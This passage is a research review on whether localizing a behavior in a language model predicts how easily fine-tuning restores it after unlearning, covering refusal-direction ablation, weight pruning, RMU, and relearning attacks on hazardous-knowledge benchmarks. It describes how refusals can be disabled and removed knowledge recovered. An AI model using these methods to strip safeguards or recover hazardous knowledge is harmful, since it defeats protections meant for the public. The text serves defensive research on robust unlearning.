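# Does localization of a behavior predict how easily fine-tuning can restore it?

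## What the question asks and how it is measured

Large language models learn things in training that their developers don't want them to learn. A model may give a usable answer to a harmful request (harmful compliance), hold detailed knowledge about dangerous pathogens, or finish an innocent sentence with a slur. Developers have many ways of trying to remove such a behavior from a trained model, but brief further training often restores it, and anyone who can download a model can train it further. In some cases researchers have traced the behavior to a small part of the network, while in others they have found no small part that accounts for it. The open question is whether this difference predicts how easily the behavior can be removed and how easily it can be restored.

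Localization could plausibly make a behavior either harder or easier to restore. If a behavior depends on a small part of the model, removing that part might eliminate the behavior with little harm to other abilities and leave nothing from which training could rebuild it. Alternatively, a small removal might be easy to repair, because the rest of the machinery is still there and training only has to replace the missing part. In that case, a behavior that many parts share would be hard to remove, but would also take a lot of training to restore once it was really gone.

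The two guesses conflict less than they seem to, because they are largely about different outcomes. The clean-cut guess is mostly about separability, meaning how far one can reduce a behavior before other abilities suffer. The easy-repair guess is about recovery, meaning the return of the behavior after further training. A behavior could be highly separable and still return within minutes of further training.

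### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. The weights are arranged in layers that process the text in order. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block (or MLP), which transforms the information at each position. When the model reads a prompt, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, activations change with every prompt. One can treat the activations at a given point in the model as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern across many activations, and moving along it strengthens or weakens the pattern.

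Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should improve the model's performance on the examples. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. Fine-tuning need not change the same weights as the edit it undoes, which is a large part of why the question is hard.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behavior. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model using a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should perform as well as before. Pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, is a less precise way to do this. A relearning attack is brief fine-tuning meant to restore what unlearning removed.

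### What "localized" can mean

A behavior is localized if it depends on a small, identifiable part of a model, and distributed if it depends on so many parts that removing any one small part does not stop it. Researchers use the word "part" for quite different things.

Localization can mean that a behavior depends on a small set of weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that zeroing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful compliance. It can also mean that the behavior depends on a short run of consecutive layers, or on a few connections between components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as the weight matrices inside heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to another.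 A behavior might depend on a few of those edges even though the components they connect are also used for many other things. Finally, localization can mean that a behavior depends on one direction in activation space. The usual example is refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely disables its refusals, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

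A behavior can be localized in one of these senses but not in another. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned are very few but scattered across the layers, so harmful compliance is localized in weights and distributed over layers. Weights in many layers may write to a direction and read from it, so a direction is not a place in the weights. The refusal result concerns activations at every layer and does not show that refusal sits in a few weights.

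Even the number of directions depends on which prompts are used to find them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction separately for 11 sets of prompts, some unsafe and others incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Pushing activations along any of them raised refusals in much the same way. When the direction for unsafe requests was removed, refusals of those requests fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. A single direction can therefore describe a group of refusals, but how broad that group is depends on the prompts.

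### How researchers find the part

Attribution is the cheapest test. It scores every part by an estimate of how much the behavior depends on it. Orgad and colleagues start from a harmful answer and compute the loss L, which is high when the model finds that answer improbable. They then score each weight W as

W × ∂L/∂W.

The negative of this score is a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps produce the answer. They score the weights on ordinary tasks in much the same way and remove from the list any weight that those tasks also need. Pruning the remaining weights then tests these estimates experimentally.

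Activation patching intervenes on activations instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace the activations at one chosen spot with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for every spot of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, not those that handle English grammar, but the result holds only for prompts like these. On large models, researchers often use attribution patching, a linear approximation that quickly estimates the effect of many such swaps.

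The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying a component's activations from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying from a spoiled run into a working one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone, a test of necessity that takes components one at a time finds neither, because the other compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this in real models, where backup attention heads become active only when researchers disable the head that normally performs the task. They cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

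Most removal experiments test only necessity. Orgad and colleagues claim "necessity but not sufficiency" for their weights, because the model collapses when those weights are kept and all others are set to zero. Losing a behavior also doesn't prove that the removed part produced it. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested it on a task whose circuit researchers already know in detail, picking the right name at the end of a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Pruning 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 attention heads of the circuit in place, but the contribution of the heads that supply the name flipped sign, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. Someone who knew only which neurons were pruned and which ability was lost might well conclude that those neurons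 had produced the ability.

How easily fine-tuning can restore a behavior depends on what remains after part of the model is removed. Fine-tuning can still use components that are intact but malfunctioning, idle backups, and everything upstream and downstream of the removed part. Testing whether that part was necessary doesn't measure any of these.

### Where the edit lands, and what it removes

Researchers can edit a model somewhere other than where a behavior is located. One example is the most studied unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, whose benchmark, WMDP, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as stand-ins for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) first included 4,157 questions, and its conference version has 3,668.

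The same group introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU draws a random direction at the start and keeps it. It then trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the activations at one chosen layer move toward a large multiple of that direction, which later layers cannot make sense of. The full loss is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget is the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and that target, L_retain is the squared change in activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance. Only three layers change, the chosen one and the two before it. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

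Li and colleagues restricted training to three layers because it saved memory and worked in practice, so the location of the edit is no evidence about where the knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for comparing the two locations, using models for which the storing weights are known. None of the standard unlearning methods in its comparison concentrated its changes on those weights. An oracle baseline that did so resisted later recovery better. Guo and colleagues make a related distinction between the parts of a model that look up a fact and the parts that carry it to the output.

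An edit can also leave the capability intact and add a safeguard that keeps the model from using it. In refusal training, for example, the model learns to decline requests but keeps the capability it would need to comply. If fine-tuning then restores compliance, it has removed the safeguard, and how quickly it did so is little evidence of where the capability is located or how hard it would be to rebuild. Unlearning, which is meant to remove the capability, can also merely teach the model not to answer. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, found that models that passed standard tests of forgetting looked different when the researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts.

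*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal. The weights after unlearning, U(θ), must share no information with the answer, Y, which is written I(U(θ), Y) = 0. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning removes that date from a model, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those the model would have had after unlearning in a world where the date was 1949. Researchers can't check this directly on a real model, so they attack the model and test whether they can recover the information.

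### Measuring what comes back

Some researchers report how much of the behavior returns, and others report how much effort it takes to restore it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) varies both the length of the fine-tuning attack and the number of examples. Its baseline is Zephyr after unlearning with NPO (negative preference optimization), another common method. Three epochs of relearning raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 26% to 51%, and an attack with 60 examples raised it to 63%.

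The number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore a behavior is a less precise measure than it looks. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edits a secret out of a model at different places, then fine-tunes on the secret until the model gives it a probability above 0.90. This took one step after an edit to the value matrix (a part of attention), three after an edit to the feedforward block, and two in an unedited model. These counts are too close to rank the locations reliably, but they do show that none of the edits made the secret hard to restore.

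How to interpret recovery depends on the data used in the fine-tuning attack. Fine-tuning on the forget set may teach the model the material again. Recovery after fine-tuning on the retain set or unrelated text is better evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because the attack never showed it the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

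Low recovery does not always mean that unlearning was robust. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attacks that use forget data, retain data or both, and also varies the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. One common optimizer restored nothing in any model and another broke every model, so neither result is evidence about robustness. Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that the attack has no working abilities to build on. Among the Llama-3.1-8B models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), those with heavy general damage recovered little, while the model unlearned with RMU, which was damaged much less, recovered 27 points of accuracy.

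High recovery scores can also be misleading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine when read. The rest had contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Measured recovery also depends on the scoring rule. When Feng and colleagues took the model's answer to be the most probable letter (A, B, C or D), attacked models returned to about their original accuracy. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, that pattern no longer held, especially for the NPO models.

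### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem of reteaching by collecting facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the year of Pac-Man's release and the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They apply unlearning to all of these facts. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them and tests it on the remaining fifth. *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, a companion post, explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if the information is still there. Guo and colleagues use a similar split, but into halves.

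Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They ran unlearning on facts written as plain text, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 held-out ones. They tried RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. In the main results, they allowed accuracy on the retain set to fall by at most 5%. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% for every method.

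That ratio is well above zero even for a model that knows nothing, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 65%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 38%. The 88% recovery rate is far enough above this to mean that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned the model on invented people with random years of birth and then unlearned those facts. The recovery rate stayed below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it was still high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, results from experiments that plant their own knowledge may not apply to knowledge learned in pretraining. The low recovery rate is also sensitive to the dataset. An earlier version accidentally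 gave some names more than one birthday, and on that version the attack did recover the facts.

Deeb and Roger used the same invented birthdays to test an edit in the wrong place. They trained only the first half of the layers on the facts, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze that half, which held the facts, and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was supposed to forget but was still 82% on the ones it was supposed to remember. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the held-out ones back to 83%. The case is artificial, and the unlearning took many attempts to work at all, but it shows how thoroughly a model can appear to forget facts it still stores.

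The design depends on the held-out facts being independent of the others. The direct check is to run the same attack on a control model that never saw the forget set. On the birthdays, this control reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the attack itself had taught very little. No such control exists for what Llama 3 learned in pretraining, so independence there depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger picked and filtered the questions.

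The TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the control possible. It covers 200 fictional authors invented by a language model, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then make it unlearn some. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), for example, tests unlearning on 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and compares the result with a model trained only on the retain set.

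Even questions about invented authors are not fully independent of one another. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model that predates TOFU, fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors, and tested it on other questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about authors it had not been trained on. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn, and without the control an evaluator would mistake that gain for recovered knowledge. In other cases the control confirms that the recovery is real. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%.

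*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) disputes what the 88% shows. Across 50 unlearning runs, forgetting that occurred before general performance began to suffer survived the attack, and only later forgetting was reversible. Robustness could collapse after as little as 0.1% disruption on the retain set, whereas Deeb and Roger allowed 5%, though the comparison is loose because their limit applied to accuracy rather than loss. If this is right, the 88% describes rough edits, and more careful ones might be harder to reverse.

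Deeb and Roger describe a case that their design would miss, and it depends on localization. Suppose an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. Training on some of the facts would then not uncover the others, so held-out accuracy would stay low even though all the information was still in the weights.

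## Theory: what determines how fast fine-tuning restores a behavior

Fine-tuning restores a behavior quickly when small changes to the weights produce a large change in the missing output. Where the behavior was located matters only if it affects the size of that change. A model small enough to solve by hand illustrates this.

### An illustration with 100 inputs

This example is an invented illustration, not an experiment. A model has 100 inputs, x_1 to x_100, all equal to 1, and its output is

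y = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + ... + w_100·x_100.

One can think of the inputs as features that earlier layers compute, and of the weights as the later part of the model that reads them. The behavior is fully present when y = 1. Removal sets y to 0, and an attacker then fine-tunes the weights with a learning rate of 0.001 and the loss

L = (1 − y)²/2.

Each step raises every weight by 0.001 × (1 − y). Because 100 weights move at once, y rises by a tenth of the remaining error, 1 − y. After T steps the error is 0.9^T, so fine-tuning restores half of the behavior in about 7 steps.

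This calculation doesn't depend on the original weights, so recovery takes 7 steps whether the behavior was localized in one weight (w_1 = 1 and the rest at 0) or distributed over all 100 (each at 0.01). Even if the behavior was localized, fine-tuning spreads it over all the weights, each of which is about 0.005 after 7 steps.

The location of the edit also makes no difference. An edit could leave w_1 at 1 and cancel it by setting w_2 to −1, and recovery would still take 7 steps. Some real unlearning may be closer to this kind of cancellation than to erasure. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, starts a new course of training rather than reversing the original one, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

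Recovery slows down when inputs are lost. If removal also fixes 99 of the inputs at 0, only one weight can still reduce the error, which shrinks by a thousandth per step, and half of the behavior takes about 693 steps to return. With ten remaining inputs, it takes about 69 steps. The speed depends on the sum of the squared inputs rather than on where the behavior was originally located, so a single remaining input with the value 10 would bring the time back down to about 7 steps.

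Localization could still matter indirectly. Destroying an input harms any other ability that needs it, so a behavior with its own inputs is easier to disable this way than one that shares its inputs with many other abilities. But this requires the inputs to be localized, and finding the few weights that read them doesn't show that they are.

The same arithmetic covers attacks that train on some facts and test on others. If the attacker trains on an example with inputs x, the output for another example with inputs x′ changes by

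0.001 × (error on x) × (x_1·x′_1 + x_2·x′_2 + ... + x_100·x′_100).

The sum in the last bracket is the tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for another. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses it to describe the return of forgotten facts as a system of linear equations, but for models that store facts as links in a graph rather than for language models. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers it as a possible explanation for why text on a related topic can restore unlearned knowledge without containing the deleted samples. The related text may overlap more with the outputs that express the knowledge than with the alternatives. This explanation applies only to knowledge learned during fine-tuning, because its assumptions about the kernel don't hold for pretraining.

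If two facts share no inputs, the kernel between them is zero, so training on one has no effect on the other. Deeb and Roger said their held-out test would miss this case.

### What the linear model leaves out

The biggest simplification is that the inputs never change. In a real network, fine-tuning also changes the features, so it can rebuild some that removal destroyed and weaken others that removal spared. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied the weakening in a setting where it was known exactly what the model had learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the expansions, for example three out of six.

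The models soon produced almost none of the deleted expansions. But when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they still treated it like a permitted expansion and predicted the continuation almost as well as possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

A linear model with fixed features explains only the fast phase, in which the behavior is suppressed and the features hardly change. In the slow phase the representations degrade, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise that accumulates over many weight updates. Halving the learning rate doubles the time suppression takes but quadruples the time before the representations degrade. Relearning also took longer when the suppressing fine-tuning had run longer, as one would expect if the surviving features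 determine how fast the behavior returns.

The illustration also overstates how much of an obstacle slow recovery is. An attacker with one surviving input could get back to 7 steps by raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, so a step count means little without the learning rate. Real attackers have less freedom, because a learning rate high enough for weak features makes the model overshoot on strong ones.

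Depth also affects how fast fine-tuning restores a behavior. In a network with many layers, the gradient for an early weight passes through all the later layers, so a broken late layer can prevent intact early layers from receiving a useful signal. The illustration also has only one task, whereas a real edit must preserve other abilities, which is usually why so many inputs survive it.

### Dominant and minor components

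The surviving features in a language model are not 100 separate inputs, so we need a way to tell strong ones from weak ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They recorded the outputs of the feedforward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B while it processed the forget set, and ranked the directions by variance. The first few, the dominant components, account for most of the variance, and many minor components account for the rest.

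They then followed the activations through unlearning and a relearning attack. Write h_o for the original activations, h_u for those after unlearning, h_r for those after the attack, and v_k for the k-th direction. The share of the change along v_k that the attack reverses is

Recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩,

where the angle brackets measure how far a change goes along v_k. A value of 1 means that the attack completely undid the change in that direction.

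Unlearning mostly altered the dominant components and left the minor ones nearly unchanged. Relearning then reversed the changes in the dominant components, often by more than 90%, while changes in the minor components largely persisted. This pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of feedforward blocks to be orthogonal to their original values. This suggests that relearning works mainly by restoring the dominant components, rather than through the minor ones that unlearning missed.

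Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the effect:

Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. The illustration with 100 inputs obeys nearly the same law, with the sum of squared inputs in place of the variance. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps.

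They also argue that more training steps may not help. Gradients from many examples on a topic add up in the dominant components, which carry what the examples have in common, but average out in the minor components, which carry what is specific to each example. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting point and assumes that a weight update moves activations equally easily in every direction. The measurements support the ordering of dominant and minor components better than they support the exact curve.

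If changes to minor components last, unlearning should make its changes there. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) does this by subtracting the average activation direction and the top K − 1 components before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − ⟨h, v_0⟩·v_0 − ⟨h, v_1⟩·v_1 − ... − ⟨h, v_(K−1)⟩·v_(K−1),

where v_0 is the direction of the average. With RMU, for instance, the loss on hazardous text becomes the squared distance between P(h), rather than h, and the random target. The dominant part of the activations no longer contributes to the loss, which leaves training with little reason to change it.

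Xiao and colleagues tested MCU on held-out facts, as Deeb and Roger did. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, MLP Breaking reduced the original model's score from 57.6% to 27.3%, but the attack raised it back to 55.8%. Adding MCU lowered the score after the attack only to 52.0%. Adding CIR, the more careful unlearning method from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, lowered it to 37.2%, and adding both lowered it to 31.6%. On the biology questions, the scores after the attack were 58.8% for MLP Breaking alone, 57.5% with MCU, 29.7% with CIR and 26.4% with both. With RMU, adding MCU alone changed the score by about one point.

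So MCU has little effect alone, and CIR accounts for most of the effect. This doesn't count against the theory, because CIR also avoids dominant components. It removes them from the gradients before each update, whereas MCU removes them from the loss.

The best evidence that the choice of components matters is a control experiment. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed equal numbers of top-ranked, middle-ranked or random directions from the loss. On the cybersecurity questions, the scores after the attack were 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. Removing random directions was no better than removing none. The biology results have the same order but differ by only about three points on a test set of roughly 29 questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose K partly by how well the model resisted relearning, which somewhat inflates the method's results.

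In a stronger attack, the attacker had the original model and fine-tuned the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. This restored accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 58.6% after unlearning with gradient ascent, but only to 28.7% after MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU.

These results don't rule out that editing minor components hides each fact separately, which could happen if those components are specific to each example. A test on held-out facts would miss this, and the stronger attack also tests on held-out facts. Low recovery in these tests is therefore good evidence that the attacker can't generalize from some facts to the rest, but weaker evidence that the facts are gone.

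### Differences that the output layer hides

Unlearning can also leave behind a feature that no test of the model's outputs would find, because the output layer ignores it. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, work out when such a difference stays hidden as training continues. They write the output of a model as

f(x) = Wᵀφ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of activations just before the output layer and W holds the weights of that layer. Let δ(x) be the difference between the activations of a never-taught control and those of the unlearned model, φ_unl(x). The unlearned model's output layer cannot tell the two apart if Wᵀδ(x) = 0 for every input x being compared.

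Now train that output layer for one step on an example x*, and suppose that the gradient is not zero. The difference remains hidden if and only if

δ(x)ᵀφ_unl(x*) = 0 for every x.

The difference must be orthogonal to the unlearned model's activations on the training example, because the gradient step adds a multiple of those activations to the output weights. If the hidden difference overlaps with them at all, the updated layer's output starts to depend on it.

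A made-up example with two features shows the effect. Suppose the output layer uses only the first feature, so W = (1, 0). On some input, the control has activations (1, 0) and the unlearned model has (1, 1), so both output 1. Training on an example with activations (1, 1) might change W to (1.1, 0.1). The control would then output 1.1 on the original input, and the unlearned model would output 1.2.

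Many differences between a model and the control can stay hidden after an update on a single training example. But if the training examples together span the activation space, an update on at least one of them will reveal any nonzero difference. A model can therefore match the control on every test and still diverge from it as soon as someone retrains the last layer.

Dolgova and colleagues also prove a limit on what precise removal can achieve. They construct a small network in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the training data makes the retrained model, which serves as the control, rely on a feature that the original model never learned. The original relies instead on a shortcut that the control hardly uses. In such a case, removing part of the original could not produce the control, however precisely one located that part, because the original lacks the feature the control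 relies on.

Their experiments use image classifiers. In the main one, they used eight unlearning methods to make a small vision transformer forget a fifth of its training data. They then froze everything before the output layer and trained a new output layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set. After this training, the models whose features differed more from the control's also differed more from it in accuracy on the forget set, some scoring higher and others lower. Correcting the mismatched features brought behavior closer to the control's, and did so more than adding random features. This makes it likely that the features were responsible, at least in classifiers. The proof covers only retraining the output layer, and most attacks on language models change much more of the model.

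### Sharp and flat minima

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attributes unlearned models' vulnerability to relearning to the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. Unlearning moves the weights to a minimum of the unlearning loss. The sharper that minimum, the more steeply the loss rises around it, and the less the weights have to change to bring back much of the knowledge. Near a minimum, moving a distance d in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about h·d²/2, so if the curvature is a hundred times higher, a tenth of the distance raises the loss by the same amount.

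Sharpness is a property of the point in weight space where the edit leaves the model. Two edits could remove the same behavior by changing the same weights and still end at minima of very different sharpness. Sharpness is also separate from how far unlearning moved the weights and how selective the edit was, both of which other researchers have tested as predictors across many models.

Fan and colleagues found sharp losses around unlearned models and tried to flatten them with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing training method. SAM looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst small change δ:

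minimize over θ: [maximum of L_forget(θ + δ) over all δ no larger than ρ] + λ · L_retain(θ).

Here L_forget is low when the model has forgotten, ρ is the size of the change to guard against, and λ weights the retain set. In practice, each step temporarily moves the weights in the direction that most undoes the forgetting, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A relearning attack changes the weights, so a model that withstands every small change should withstand a short attack.

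However, an attack may not stay within ρ. *SAUL* (2026), which builds a different unlearning method on SAM, cautions that robustness to weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. The attack may also change weights that the edit did not, as Fan and colleagues note of RMU.

Xiao and colleagues compared SAM with MCU and found its benefits inconsistent. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions after the relearning attack, so lower is better. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

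| Questions | Unlearning method | Nothing added | With SAM | With MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU and CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Biology | RMU | 49.8 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Biology | RMU and CIR | 47.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
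| Biology | MLP Breaking and CIR | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 |

SAM's effect on recovery ranges from a drop of 14.6 points to a rise of 1.7. With gradient ascent and NPO, it lowered recovery by about five to seven points on biology but did not lower it on cybersecurity. Where recovery dropped most, accuracy on the MMLU exam also fell, from 63.7% to 57.2%. The 47.4 in the table may be a copying error, because the results for MLP Breaking with SAM on a separate dataset of historical dates have exactly the same figures.

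Xiao and colleagues conclude that MCU's gains are more reliable and more substantial than SAM's. The table supports "more reliable", since MCU lowers recovery in all eight rows, but not "more substantial". SAM has the lower score in five of the eight rows, including the one with the suspect figure, and its best results beat MCU by several points.

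## Controlled experiments on small models and planted knowledge

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact, and comparing attribution methods only shows whether they agree. Some researchers have therefore built models in which they know where facts are stored, either by restricting training on new facts to chosen weights or by using networks small enough to interpret directly. They can then compare the effects of editing the correct weights with those of editing other weights.

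### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, began with a disappointing result. They used three existing localization methods to choose a tenth of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, then ran unlearning on those vectors alone. All three did slightly worse than a random choice. Value vectors are weights in the feedforward blocks. Each block outputs a weighted sum,

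M = m_1·v_1 + m_2·v_2 + ... + m_d·v_d,

where the coefficients m_i depend on the text and the value vectors v_i do not. Earlier interpretability work suggests that these vectors hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in known value vectors to test whether the methods had picked the wrong vectors or whether picking the right ones doesn't help. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on 90% of the TOFU questions, which gave them control models that had never been taught the rest. They then chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining questions, the forget set, so everything the model learned from it had to be stored in those vectors. Finally, they ran unlearning on either those vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors.

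They scored each run by its balance of forgetting and retention. They measured memory by extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from only a small part of its beginning. Blending the original and unlearned weights in different proportions gives a curve of forgetting against retention. The table shows the area under that curve, where higher is better. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

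| Unlearning method | Llama, wrong vectors | Llama, right vectors | OLMo, wrong vectors | OLMo, right vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Editing the right vectors was better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Results were just as mixed on a second measure, forgetting at the point where general usefulness has dropped to 95%, and all p-values on both measures were above 0.3. A smaller test on synthetic personal records also found no significant difference.

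The likely reason is that none of these methods specifies what the value vectors should become. Each one optimizes a result further downstream, which many different weight changes can produce. Lee and colleagues tested this with a much tighter objective, training the feedforward output at every layer to match the control's. Changing the wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. This resembles the earlier illustration in which w_2 = −1 cancels w_1 = 1.

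However, Lee and colleagues drew both the right and wrong vectors at random from the whole model, so the two sets sat side by side in the same blocks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about editing the wrong layers, which Deeb and Roger managed only after many attempts.

More importantly, Lee and colleagues tested separability and never tried to restore the knowledge, so their experiment doesn't show whether it can be recovered. Editing the wrong vectors leaves the planted ones unchanged, and a score based on outputs cannot detect this. An attack that trains the model on some facts and tests it on others might detect it, if one shared change were suppressing all of them.

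Overlap with other knowledge seems to matter more for separability. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. They separated biology from other topics to different degrees using gradient routing, which restricts the updates from chosen texts to chosen weights. They then ran the same three unlearning methods on every model. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other topics as the least separated one under WGA and RMU, and about three quarters as much under the third method.

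Gradient routing also concentrates biology knowledge in fewer weights, so localization changed along with overlap and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the unlearning methods had no information about where that knowledge was stored, so more accurate targeting doesn't explain the benefit. Wybitul and colleagues did not test relearning either.

### A relearning test with known weights

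*LACUNA* includes a relearning test. It plants the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It divides the people into six groups and lets each group's data change only its own random 5% of the trainable weights. The oracle baseline applies gradient difference only to the weights that hold the forget set.

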